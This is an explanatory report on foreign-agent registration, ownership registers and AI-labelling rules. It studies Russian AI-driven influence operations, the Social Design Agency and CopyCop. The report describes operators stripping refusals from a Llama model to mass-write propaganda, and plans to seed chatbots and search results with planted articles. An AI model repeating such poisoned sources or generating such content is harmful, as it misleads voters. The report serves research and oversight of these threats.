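# Ownership and funding disclosure rules for state-backed AI content operations

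## What the rules ask for and what they would have to show

A state-backed AI content operation is a campaign, funded or directed by a government, that makes or spreads content produced largely with artificial intelligence, such as news sites, videos, cloned voices, invented experts and social media accounts. Some governments run these campaigns openly, but many hide their role. Several kinds of law might reveal it, though legislators wrote most of them for other purposes, such as regulating lobbying or preventing company fraud and money laundering. Each law requires someone to put information on record, and how much those records can reveal depends on which parts of the operation they cover.

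### From payer to reader

An operation is usually a chain of five parties. A state payer, such as a ministry or an intelligence service, supplies the money and the aims. An intermediary, often a marketing firm, turns them into contracts. An operator runs the AI tools and accounts day to day. An outlet (a website, channel or profile) publishes the result, and a reader sees it. The AI content producer, meaning the person, firm or network that makes and publishes the AI-generated content, is usually the operator, though an intermediary may do the work itself.

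Suppose a ministry hires a public relations agency, the agency hires a firm in another country, and the firm pays a freelancer in cryptocurrency to fill a website that looks like a local newspaper. The sponsor's name can be lost at each step. Front organisations and shell companies make this easier. A front organisation is a company, institute or outlet that presents itself as independent while acting for a hidden sponsor. A shell company has little or no business of its own and exists to hold money or pass it on.

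The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, finds a similar structure in the cases it investigates. EEAS (2026) describes operations in layers, with state actors who plan and finance them at the bottom, then the contractors and proxies who carry them out, then digital infrastructure, and content on the surface. The EEAS recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, of which 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 the year before. It attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. Attribution is a reasoned finding that a particular state or organisation is behind an operation. The EEAS could not attribute the remaining 65%, although those incidents showed signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese networks.

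The same investigators sorted about 3,000 of the most active channels by their tie to a state. Only 9.5% were openly official or state-controlled, while 86% were "state-aligned", a category that EEAS counts as covert but leaves unattributed. The sample was selective, and 88% of the material was on X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from its rivals. The "state-aligned" group is hard to interpret because it may mix paid fronts with people who repeat a government's line without pay, whom a funding rule would not cover.

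### Which rule covers which link

Foreign-agent registration covers the link between the state payer and those who work for it. It requires anyone acting for a foreign principal (a foreign government, party, organisation or person) to declare publicly that they do so, what the work consists of and what it pays. The oldest and most copied law of this kind is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, or FARA. Possible triggers for the duty to register include acting under foreign direction and receiving foreign money. A separate US criminal statute, Section 951, makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General, but it requires no label or public filing.

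Ownership registers cover the companies between the state and the content operation. A good register records each company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The owner or director named on a company's papers may be a nominee, a person who lends their name to someone else, so a register that nobody checks can have every entry filled in and still be wrong.

Payments are harder to trace when they move outside the banks. Cryptocurrency moves between addresses, which are strings of characters that anyone can create without proving their identity. Most networks make transfers public but don't record names. Exchanges, the businesses that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, do collect names, because many countries require them to check who their customers are. Blockchain analysis tries to infer who controls an address from the public transaction record and outside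 data. Payments are often made in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers tie their value to an ordinary currency such as the dollar or the rouble, so that a fee does not lose value in transit.

Account and domain records can help identify the operator. A fake newspaper needs a domain name, a web host, email addresses, social media profiles and an AI service, and each supplier keeps some record of its customer, perhaps a payment card or a login address. These business records are mostly private. If the operator signed up under a false name, the payment details may still be real.

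The last step is the disclosure label, a notice on the content itself that names the sponsor, so readers see it without searching. For FARA, the U.S. Code's *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023) requires a registered agent to include a "conspicuous statement" that the material is distributed on behalf of the foreign principal and that the Department of Justice has more information on file.

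An operation is legible when outsiders can tell which state pays for it and who runs it, soon enough to act on that information. Timing is part of the definition because much of this activity follows the election calendar. In the elections that EEAS monitored in 2025, Russian campaigns attacked candidates months ahead and the integrity of the vote in the last weeks. An accurate filing that appears after the election is useful to historians and prosecutors but comes too late to inform voters.

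### Publicity instead of a ban

Concern about untraceable payments is as old as FARA. Celler (1937), *Propaganda. Foreign propaganda, report to accompany H. R. 1591*, gave the House Judiciary Committee's reasons for supporting the bill that became the Act. Congressional investigators had found that foreign governments were supplying people in the United States with funds and materials to influence American policy. Many of the payments came in cash from a foreign consul. The committee inferred that the work was of a kind "not to stand careful scrutiny", and the US District Court for the District of Columbia later reproduced its words in *United States v. Peace Information Center* (1951).

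The committee proposed to make foreign agents identify themselves publicly or face penalties, but not to ban their propaganda. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (Barry, 2026), an essay on the statute's failings, quotes the committee's assurance that "such propaganda is not prohibited". The committee expected the "spotlight of pitiless publicity" to deter agents.

Informing the public and deterring the propagandist are different aims that depend on different conditions. Information helps only if it reaches the people the message is meant to sway. Deterrence works only if the sponsor, or at least a contractor, has something to lose from exposure. An American lobbying firm with other clients usually does, but an anonymous freelancer abroad may not.

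The U.S. Supreme Court divided over these aims in *Meese v. Keene*, decided in 1987. Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three films from the National Film Board of Canada about nuclear war and acid rain, but he did not want to be known for spreading "political propaganda", the statute's name for such material at the time. Five justices upheld the term. They reasoned that the Act did not stop Keene from getting or showing the films, that it gave viewers more to judge them by, and that he was free to add his own explanation. Justice Blackmun, writing for the three dissenters, thought Congress had intended publicity to suppress such material. He cited the 1937 "spotlight" passage and a Justice Department official who told Congress in 1941 that propaganda goes flat in the light, like champagne.

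As evidence of harm, Keene had a Gallup poll in which 49.1% of respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown foreign films that the Justice Department classified as political propaganda. The effect was large, but the poll tested the loaded phrase "political propaganda", which did not appear on the film's label. The majority answered that four decades of the law had produced no sign of fewer foreign films in circulation, although in a related case the distributor of one of the three films had lost customers over the classification. In 1995 Congress replaced the phrase with "informational materials" but kept "foreign agent" in the Act.

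### Four questions for any disclosure rule

Whether a rule shows who owns and funds an operation depends on the answers to four questions, which apply to company registers as well as video labels.

- Does the rule cover the operator? A law may apply only to people inside the country, or only to those who take instructions from abroad.
- Does anyone make a true record? The operator can file nothing, or file a lie. Sometimes a better record comes from a third party with no reason to lie, such as an exchange or a web host.
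- Can outsiders connect the record with other records? A filing that links a ministry to an agency is of little help if nothing links the agency to the website. A domain name, a company number or a wallet address in the filing would do it.
- Does the information reach the audience while the content is still circulating?

The Canadian films do well on the first three. The Film Board's New York office had been on the register since 1947, so the law covered it and it complied. The label named the agent and the principal and pointed to a file that anyone could inspect. But the Justice Department told the court that the labelling duty did not cover someone like Keene, who only obtained and showed the films. Blackmun saw that if recipients can remove the label, the information never reaches the public. A person who downloads a labelled video today and reposts it without the label is in much the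 same position as Keene.

A false entry in an ownership register matters less if an exchange holds the real customer's passport and an investigator can obtain it. No single rule therefore has to identify who is behind an operation on its own, but investigators must be able to connect the partial records that different rules produce.

### AI labels, funding labels and findings of falsehood

Legal requirements to label AI content have become much more common, but these labels show how someone made the content, while funding labels show who paid for it. A fact-checker or court may separately find that the content's claims are false. An AI label, a funding label and a finding of falsehood can each apply without the others.

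The European Commission's own examples show how far apart they are. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, include among such texts a storm warning that a weather service generates with AI. Unless a person has reviewed it, the warning needs a label, though it may be perfectly accurate and no foreign state has anything to do with it. The Canadian films are the reverse case. People made them, a foreign government paid, and the law required the same notice whether or not they were right about acid rain. (One of them won an Oscar.)

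The AI-labelling duty falls on the "deployer", the person or firm that uses the AI system under its own authority. In the Commission's reading, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. By the same logic, a ministry that buys a stream of articles and leaves the choice of tools to the agency does not have to label them. The agency does, but its label only has to disclose that AI generated or altered the text, not that the ministry commissioned it.

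Text also needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publication. Fabricated articles should fail that test, but accurate, one-sided articles checked by a paid editor could pass. The Commission wants readers to be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details, which is a small step towards showing who is behind a site. But the details may be those of a person, a company or merely a "function", so a campaign could give the name of a front organisation.

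AI systems must also put machine-readable marks in what they generate. The Commission does not accept these in place of a visible label, because people cannot see them without special tools. The marks may help investigators spot machine-made material in bulk, but they do not identify who ordered it.

The EEAS defines foreign manipulation as conduct that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and says most of this conduct is not illegal. The content does not have to be false. A network of a hundred fake local papers can print only true stories and still deceive its readers about who publishes them.

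### Hidden operators and honest outlets

The obvious objection to disclosure rules is that their targets will ignore them. An operator who registers is no longer covert, so a register will tend to list those who did not mind publicity. Barry finds this weakness in FARA because the Act applies to conduct within the United States, the relationship between agent and principal is hard to prove, and the Justice Department unit in charge relies on voluntary compliance. EEAS adds that states outsource because it makes attribution harder and lets them deny involvement.

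A disclosure duty can be useful even when the operator breaks it, because failing to register is itself an offence, and a prosecutor need not show that the propaganda was false or did any damage. The 1937 committee relied on this when it paired openness with penalties. A sponsor who ignores every register still has to buy hosting and pay people, which leaves records with firms that don't share the wish to hide. How often those records expose the sponsor is an empirical question, and the answer differs from tool to tool.

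The other worry is that the rules could harm people who comply. Under the U.S. Code, a registration statement must give the registrant's business addresses and all home addresses, which could put a journalist with enemies at risk. According to PolicyRisk's *Definitions* (2026), a foreign principal can be almost any person or group outside the United States, not only a government. Barry argues that wording this broad and vague covers routine civic activity and invites politically influenced enforcement.

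Governments elsewhere have abused such laws. EEAS reports that Russia has used its foreign-agent legislation, together with its laws on extremism, treason and terrorism, against independent journalists and critics of the war in Ukraine. More than 1,000 people and organisations have been targeted. That count covers all of these laws, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the foreign-agent rules alone.

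A disclosure trigger that catches more state-backed operations also tends to catch more independent publishers. If the law requires proof of foreign direction, a contractor three steps removed from a government ministry can plausibly deny having received any. If foreign money is enough, the case is much easier to prove, but a newspaper with a grant from a foreign charity has the same duty to disclose as the ministry's front organisation.

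## How state-backed AI content operations are paid for and run

Two Russian operations are unusually well documented because someone leaked the operators' files to journalists. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm, runs influence campaigns for the Russian presidential administration. CopyCop, which many researchers call Storm-1516, is a network of fake news sites built largely around one American living in Moscow. The SDA has a large staff, while CopyCop has needed very few people to run its sites, so they leave different kinds of records.

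### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency (SDA), which Ilya Gambashidze founded in 2002, is one of several contractors that make propaganda for foreign audiences under Kremlin supervision. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject, a research group that tracks Russian operations, studied a leaked user directory from an internal chat server. The directory listed SDA staff alongside Kremlin officials and people from the Internet Development Institute and ANO Dialog. gnidaproject also treats Struktura, which is formally a separate organisation, as part of the SDA's operation.

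The SDA's chain of command is clearer than its corporate structure. In a November 2026 decision, the Council of the EU found that the presidential administration finances and controls the SDA's campaigns, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet in exile. Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, must approve major operations abroad. Sofia Zakharova, an official in its communications technology directorate, oversees part of the daily work.

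The EU sanctioned the firm in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain in October 2024. Governments have since sanctioned staff as well. Britain added 49 people in May 2026, including writers, translators and video makers, and the EU added 24 employees in November.

The SDA's best-known campaign, Doppelgänger, places invented stories on copies of real news sites. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed 73 files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026, that contain the SDA's newer plans. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a programme called Project 2026, which targets search engines and chatbots as well as people. Chatbots learn from text collected from the web, and many also search the web before they answer, so an operator who can fill the pages they draw on may reach readers who would never visit a Russian site.

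The files describe several parts of this plan:

- For Armenia, the SDA proposed a copy of Wikipedia with invented crimes by a leading politician. Editors would watch which pages drew the most readers and insert their own material there. The proposal, dated 14 April 2026, aimed for 5,000 visitors a day within three months, and called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian role.
- For Germany, a planning document from January 2026 counted 200,000 web pages already created. The monthly targets were to edit 100 articles for search engines and to "train" six AI platforms on edited articles. At that rate people would touch one page in two thousand each month, so software has to produce nearly all of the site.
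- For Western policy readers, there were fake think tanks. One website, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", rewrote a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations so that it concluded Europe was in political and economic crisis. The original paper reached no such conclusion.
- For France, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, found a project called "AI News" that would produce hundreds of videos for six social networks.

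Both teams of reporters show who controls the money, but neither gives a budget total, a payroll or a bank account from the files. In the leaked chats, Zakharova discusses funding and says she is waiting for approval from "SVK", almost certainly Kiriyenko, who has those initials. In another chat she describes "working through the financial aspect" of placing commentators in Israeli media. The files also mention a contractor chosen to build a database of 10,000 opinion leaders' accounts, and 17 to 19 "project contractors" who shared particular stories on social media. The published material doesn't include the contracts or invoices that an ordinary company would have for each of these arrangements.

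Staff numbers are also approximate. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), which draws on hacked correspondence, describes a team of hundreds that includes Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the ministry's university. The firm claimed 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks in a promotional video that Laine and Morozova (2024) found in an earlier leak.

Most of the 2026 files carry no SDA logo, and Laine and colleagues warn that many have no clear author, so a given plan might have come from the Kremlin or from somewhere else. Bloomberg used historical internet address records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots had existed. Almost all of them were hosted at one Russian address that also appears in the files. This makes a forgery unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the SDA carried out every plan.

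### CopyCop and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise

John Mark Dougan, a former Marine and former deputy sheriff from Palm Beach County, Florida, moved to Russia in 2016. Since 2021 he has worked with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank run by Valery Korovin and co-founded by the ultranationalist writer Alexander Dugin. In October 2024 The Washington Post reported on more than 150 documents, obtained by a European intelligence service, that linked Dougan and Korovin to Yury Khoroshenky, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. He is listed in the documents as Khoroshevsky. European security officials placed him in Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political interference.

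In November 2026 hackers published chats, emails and files from Dougan's computers. Lyndell (2026) reports in *Johnny on the spot* that Khoroshenky worked under cover as a deputy director of the Center. If so, the Center is a front organisation in the strict sense, because it presents itself as a think tank but has an intelligence officer on its staff.

The payments to Dougan were small. The Verge Today (2024), summarising the Post's documents, dates the first deposits into his bank account to April 2022. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake sites in 2022 and 2023. According to *CORRECTIV* (2026), Faktenfackel's German summary of findings by the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, Khoroshevsky announced a transfer in August 2022, and a receipt followed for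 108,000 roubles, about €1,500 at the time, "for August and the technology". In 2025 Dougan complained about a budget of roughly $3,000 a month.

Cryptocurrency was not needed for these payments. A rouble transfer between Russian accounts leaves a good record, but the record sits with a Russian bank that no Western court can order to produce it. (Lyndell also describes Dougan as a small cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU, a separate service.)

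Dougan told CORRECTIV that he advises the Center, that nobody paid him to run his site DC Weekly, and that he never took money from anyone named Yuri. Faktenfackel points out that this denial does not rule out payments from the Center or through other senders.

That money bought the Russian side a program that publishes articles on its own. Bernhard (2026), in *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"*, calls it the heart of the campaign. It filled more than 40 sites with thousands of AI-written articles, using stored instructions for the model to write as a "pro-Russian journalist". The sites posed as local American papers, though there were also French, Ukrainian and Swahili ones. In a slide from one of his presentations, Dougan claims that 181 sites launched in May 2024 alone.

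*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, lists more than 300 new CopyCop sites in the year to September 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany and at least 141 at France. The operators registered all 35 of the new American sites on 29 January 2025.

Recorded Future also concluded that CopyCop probably writes its articles with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download and run. Other developers have altered copies of these models to remove their refusals. Dougan had mentioned an uncensored Llama model at a Moscow round table, and a French television interview showed a script on his screen that restarts a program for running models on one's own computer. One published article still contained the model's reply to its instructions, including a January 2023 knowledge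 cutoff, which is close to the March 2023 cutoff of the Llama version the analysts suspected. Models often misstate their own cutoffs, so the analysts name two candidates and call the match only likely.

### What the investigators established

Recorded Future's analysts used domain registrations, shared servers and the text of the articles, which are strong evidence that the sites belong together. One site, for example, was hosted at a Russian address that almost certainly also hosts Dougan's personal projects. Based on such links, the company judges it "very likely" that Dougan runs the network with support from the Center and the GRU. These methods don't reveal payments, though, and the company relies on the Post and the US Treasury for information about the GRU's funding.

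According to gnidaproject, the Treasury stated as fact when it announced sanctions that a GRU unit gave the Center and its "U.S.-based facilitators" money and guidance to build an AI server and a network of 100 websites. A sanctions notice gives a government's conclusion without the evidence behind it. The receipts from the 2026 hack fit that conclusion, but Faktenfackel notes that they don't show that the man who sent them belonged to the GRU. CORRECTIV could check only samples of the hacked data, and its anonymous source described the data as incomplete.

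According to Recorded Future, work by several organisations, including VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, broadly supports its account of CopyCop's aims, targets and infrastructure, and of Dougan's part in it. VIGINUM also found that bots associated with the SDA were one of the main channels for spreading photographs of the blue Stars of David that appeared on Paris buildings in 2023. The separate claim that GRU agents organised the painting comes from an unnamed Kremlin source of the investigative group Dossier.

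Researchers disagree about Dougan's role since 2025. gnidaproject found no clear evidence that he still runs the websites, although it recognised his voice in one later video. In September 2025, Recorded Future still considered him very likely to be their operator. CORRECTIV found nothing concrete in the hacked data that ties him to the campaign against Germany's 2025 election, which the German government attributes to the Center.

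The two operations also overlap. The SDA leak contains a report on a false story from June 2025 that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) links the hoax to the SDA based on that report. gnidaproject is certain that the Storm-1516 team wrote it. Because Zakharova passed the report to a contact in the leaked chats, gnidaproject concludes that the team at least coordinates its work with her, which would connect a network with GRU funding to the presidential administration. Baker and Bengani say only that the SDA tracked the story's success. Russia is clearly the sponsor, but even the leaked files don't establish which agency's budget paid for this story or whose staff made the video.

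### What AI does to the paper trail

Russia interfered in the 2016 American election with what The New York Times' *Once a Sheriff's Deputy in Florida, Now a Source of Disinformation* calls an army of trolls. The article suggests that Dougan might have been doing much the same alone eight years later. The earlier operation, the Internet Research Agency, had many employees, and one of them became a whistleblower who described its quotas for social media posts. An operation with hardly any staff has few potential whistleblowers and needs few employment contracts, translators' invoices or office leases.

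Running the model in-house means one fewer outside company can observe the operation. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Anthropic's model Claude to churn out articles. An AI company can inspect and close the account of someone who works that way. CopyCop seems to generate its articles on a server that its operators control, in which case no AI company has a log of the requests. According to the Treasury, the GRU paid for the server.

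Bulk publishing also weakens rules that apply to individual outlets, such as media ownership registers, because an outlet may be gone by the time somebody looks up its owner. Recorded Future's French count averages nearly one new site a day from February to June 2025. Copies of some sites were hosted at the addresses of others, so taking down one site left its content online. According to gnidaproject, Storm-1516 has mostly built a throwaway site for each story since 2025 and reserved larger networks for elections, such as Moldova's, for which it built at least 175 sites.

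AI may also have removed some of the clues that used to expose these operations. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) notes that older bot farms needed a lot of labour and posted in repetitive patterns, which helped researchers and platforms find them. But AI models can leave new clues. Some CopyCop articles ended with a note from the model about how it had rewritten the text, and Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals also makes it worse at following instructions.

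The effect is smaller than this suggests, for two reasons. The SDA has adopted AI but still employs many writers and translators, dozens of whom governments have sanctioned. Its managers also hold meetings, write progress reports and ask for approval, because the ministry or presidential office funding the work wants to know what it got for its money. AI has little effect on this reporting.

These operations still need people to distribute their content. The Burj Khalifa report credits 19 "project contractors" with sharing the video abroad. RFE/RL found that the report doesn't name them but describes foreign bloggers with millions of followers who spread the story. If such people are paid for their posts, those who live in countries with disclosure laws may have to declare the payments.

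A small operation also stores its sensitive records in fewer places. The chats, receipts, stored instructions and a working copy of the publishing program all came from Dougan's computers. At a larger firm, an intruder might have had to break into several systems to collect as much.

### How far the operations reach

The number of sites is weak evidence of their influence. According to DiResta, generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether these campaigns change public opinion remains an open question.

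Of the 35 American sites that Recorded Future identified in the CopyCop network, only six had carried one of the network's invented stories or drawn a mention on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. The rewritten news gives the sites some credibility for later use, but most of it probably has few readers.

Internal figures need even more caution. According to the SDA files, the Burj Khalifa story drew an estimated 86 million views, about 10 million of them brought in by the contractors. RFE/RL could not verify the total. Views can also come from bots or from people who don't believe the story, and whoever wrote the report had an incentive to impress the people who approve the funding. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins, said on the Lawfare podcast that he sees a feedback loop in which collective fear of influence operations helps keep so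 many contractors in the field.

Some stories spread widely. In late 2023 DC Weekly carried a false story that Zelensky had bought yachts, and Senator Thom Tillis, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and JD Vance, then a senator, all repeated the claim or alluded to it. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads, and have reached category five. Category three means a story has spread across several platforms, category four that it has reached mainstream media, and category five that a celebrity or other prominent person has amplified it. A story can score highly without changing anyone's mind.

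Recent elections have gone badly for the sponsors. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won decisively in June 2026 despite false stories about his health and a villa in France, and the plan to keep Viktor Orbán in power in Hungary failed in April. These results don't prove that the campaigns had no effect, since nobody knows how people would have voted without them. But Lyndell, who read the SDA's correspondence, also concludes that its team has had more failures than successes.

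It is too early to judge the attempt to influence chatbots. *Russische Medienfälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a case documented by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Three days after an article was forged in the name of the French magazine Le Point, Google's AI overview presented it as true. The case comes from a set of 906 Russian fakes in the names of real media, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. The Wikipedia copies look less likely to work. A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation told Bloomberg that such copies rarely last because they lack the editors to keep them current. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, worries more about small languages, where AI companies have fewer specialists to keep manipulated sources out of the training data.

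### How the two operations came to light

Researchers at Clemson University exposed CopyCop's operator by tracing DC Weekly to an internet address belonging to Dougan. *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* reports that he denied any connection with the site when a NewsGuard reporter asked him. Finding out who was sending him money took longer and required documents from inside the operation. The Post published its account about two weeks before the 2024 American election, two and a half years after the first deposits. gnidaproject's *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE* acknowledges that the project's researchers had been sceptical about the Center's involvement until then.

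Once investigators knew the pattern, they worked faster. Pfaller, Schmid and Sadeghi (2025), in *Russian Propagandist Turns His Sights to German Election*, published a list of 102 AI-generated German sites, compiled with CORRECTIV, a month before the vote, so German voters could learn about the network before they voted. EU sanctions on Dougan followed in December 2025, and the hack came eleven months later.

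Governments named the SDA's sponsor early. The EU imposed sanctions in 2023, and in 2024 the US Justice Department released an affidavit in which an FBI agent stated that the firm was under the Russian presidential administration's "direction and control". Journalists added much of the detail from leaks in 2024 and 2026. Their reporting also disrupted the work. *Doppelganger* (Bernhard, Hock and Thust, 2024) describes how a Ukrainian service provider cut off its Russian customer after CORRECTIV sent it questions. In Armenia, Laine and colleagues published the SDA's plans eleven days before the vote, but the internet provider did not suspend the three suspected Wikipedia copies until two days after it.

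Leaks may also become rarer, because operators learn from them. After the 2024 leak, which included minutes of meetings with officials, Zakharova demanded to know why Gambashidze had taken notes. By June 2025, a colleague was reporting to her that the webcams and microphones in the office laptops had been physically disconnected.

None of these investigations reports that a foreign-agent filing or beneficial-ownership entry revealed the sponsor. The closest thing to a disclosure record is the registration of a group of pro-Russian sites, including erevan.one, with Russia's communications regulator. Their official operator appears to be a company called SNG Media, and only a leaked presentation connected it to the SDA. CORRECTIV's investigation of Doppelgänger's technical suppliers led to a London building where more than 5,000 companies, many of them shells, have their registered address.

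FARA, the American foreign-agent registration law, applies to conduct within the United States, so it was poorly suited to reaching Dougan, who works in Moscow. gnidaproject takes the Treasury's phrase "U.S.-based facilitators" to mean Dougan himself, despite his Moscow address. If the Treasury meant people living in the United States, they are the only part of CopyCop that FARA could have required to register.

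## How foreign-agent registration works in the United States and what it has produced

Under FARA, the duty to register depends on whom a person acts for, how they came to act, what they do and where they do it. Some people who meet all of these tests are exempt. An invented case shows how the tests apply. A web designer in Ohio agrees to run a news site of AI-written articles about American aid to Ukraine for a public relations firm in Moscow. The firm works for the Russian government, but the designer has dealt only with the firm.

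### Who has to register

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026), any company based abroad is a foreign principal, so the Moscow firm qualifies even if nobody can prove its link to the government. The registration form includes a question about whether a foreign government owns, directs or finances the client, but the designer can only report what they know. An honest filing could therefore name the Moscow firm without mentioning a government link.

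The designer is an agent if they act at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of the firm. Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act ("FARA")* (2026), a law firm's guide to the statute, notes that this requires neither a contract nor a fee. "Request" is the vaguest of these words, and only one court decision has touched on what kind of request is enough. The Justice Department has said it looks for evidence of "tasking", meaning that the principal gave the agent a job to do.

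Adding a second agency between the Moscow firm and the designer would not remove the duty to register. The Act covers people who act "directly or through any other person", including those who work for an intermediary that a foreign principal directs or largely finances. But each additional intermediary makes the case harder to prove and a claim of ignorance more believable, which matters because the criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

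The agent must also do at least one of four things within the United States:

- engage in political activities, which include anything intended to influence any section of the American public on US policy or on a foreign government's interests
- work as a public relations counsel, publicity agent, information-service employee or political consultant
- collect or hand out money for the principal
- represent the principal before US officials.

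A site about aid to Ukraine meets the first description and probably the second. Covington notes that the Act has no minimum threshold, so a short run of articles could be enough. It does not matter whether the articles are true or whether a person or a model wrote them.

The designer works in Ohio, so the work meets the Act's requirement of conduct within the United States. That would be less certain if the designer did the same job from Moscow. Barry considers this requirement one of the Act's weaknesses, but the Justice Department's FARA Unit has sometimes read it very broadly. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the unit rejected the argument that people who are abroad when they do the work need not register. In another opinion, it found enough of a connection where a company's online platform was "clearly viewable in the United States".

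Under the Justice Department's interpretation, FARA could cover CopyCop's imitation American newspapers even though John Mark Dougan lives in Moscow. No federal court has ruled on that interpretation. Even if a court accepted it, prosecutors would still have to get the defendant into an American courtroom.

### The exemptions

The registration tests are so broad that, read literally, they should produce tens of thousands of registrants. Covington put the number at about 550 in March 2026. Apart from non-compliance, which it calls common, Covington mainly attributes the gap to the exemptions.

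Probably the most widely used exemption covers political work that directly furthers the genuine business of a foreign corporation. Even a company wholly owned by a foreign government can rely on it, as long as the government does not direct the work and the work does not directly promote the government's political interests. The designer could not use it for a site about Ukraine. A contractor who filled a site with articles supporting a state energy company's new pipeline would have a better argument, because the commercial and political aims are hard to separate.

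The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA), which covers lobbyists in general, creates another gap. An agent with a private foreign client can register under that law instead, which is less burdensome and carries less stigma. This exemption isn't available if the client is a foreign government or political party, or if one of them is the main beneficiary. Some of the work must also be lobbying, so an agent who only does publicity can't use it. But a government can make the exemption appear to apply by acting through a private company. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would make lobbyists name any foreign government or party that helps direct their work. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act: 2025 Annual Review* (2026), another law firm's guide, reports that the House version has struggled.

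Scholarly work is exempt too, but the Department's regulations deny the exemption to anyone engaged in political activities. A real research institute with a foreign grant can often rely on it, but a fake think tank that rewrites papers to suit a ministry should not be able to. The Act also excludes genuine American news organisations if US citizens own at least 80% of them and no foreign principal owns, directs or finances them. The designer's site fails the last condition, but an outsider would need to see its accounts to show this.

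The exemptions from registration may soon change. In January 2025 the Department of Justice's *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* proposed to replace the main business exemption's wording with a test of whose interests the work mostly serves. That would have made the exemption less clearly available to foreign companies. In August 2026 the Department announced that it was considering a final rule that adopts many but not all of the proposals. According to Covington, the Department now expects the rule to widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use. *Final Rules (Finally)?* (2026), published on FARA.us, a website devoted to the statute, adds that the Department has not said when it will decide whether to adopt a rule.

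### What a registrant files

If no exemption applies, the designer has ten days to register. The main filing describes the registrant. Two exhibits, now combined in one form, identify the foreign principal and set out the agreement, including what the agent will do and for how much. Employees who work on the account each file their own short form.

After registering, the agent must report its activities, income and spending every six months. It must also put the conspicuous statement on any "informational materials" and send the Department a copy within 48 hours of starting to distribute them. Omitting the statement carries up to six months in prison and a $5,000 fine, while wilful failure to register carries up to five years and $250,000.

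The Department of Justice publishes registrations, individual agents, foreign principals and filed documents as open data through its *FARA.gov API*, so anyone can search thousands of contracts without asking permission. *China's influence machine* (Schmad, 2026) used these public records to put Chinese influence spending in the United States at nearly $80 million, spread over propaganda, lobbying and attempts to shape policy.

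A foreign agent's contract should be on file within days, but the first six-monthly report can arrive about seven months into the job. If a campaign starts in the summer before a November election, the public would see the plan before the vote but wouldn't see most of the spending until afterward.

The label rules date from before social media. FARA.us' *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations* describes how the January 2025 proposal would modernise them. The label would include the registration number and the principal's country. It would appear in the author's byline or biography on an opinion article, and at the beginning and end of a video. On websites and social media profiles that the agent controls, it would appear on the "home" and "about" pages with a link to the filing. The August 2026 announcement promises "clarity on labeling digital media" but does not specify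 which of these details will be kept. The link would be an improvement because it would let the website's readers find the contract.

Foreign agents often declare the kind of work that content operations involve. The Congressional Research Service and graduate students at Texas A&M University analysed registrations from 2001 to 2021 and found public relations in 59.7% of the entries and lobbying in 28.4%. One entry can fall into several categories. Saudi Arabia and Japan had the most registrations, with 148 each, and China had 104. Eight of the nine countries with more than 100 are American allies or partners, which suggests that the register mainly shows who buys influence openly.

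According to FARA.us' *Origins and Purpose*, the number of registrants peaked in the late 1980s, fell sharply after the LDA exemption of 1995 and has recovered since 2016. The fall is a poor measure of how much foreign governments cared about American opinion, since many agents had moved to the LDA register.

### Section 951

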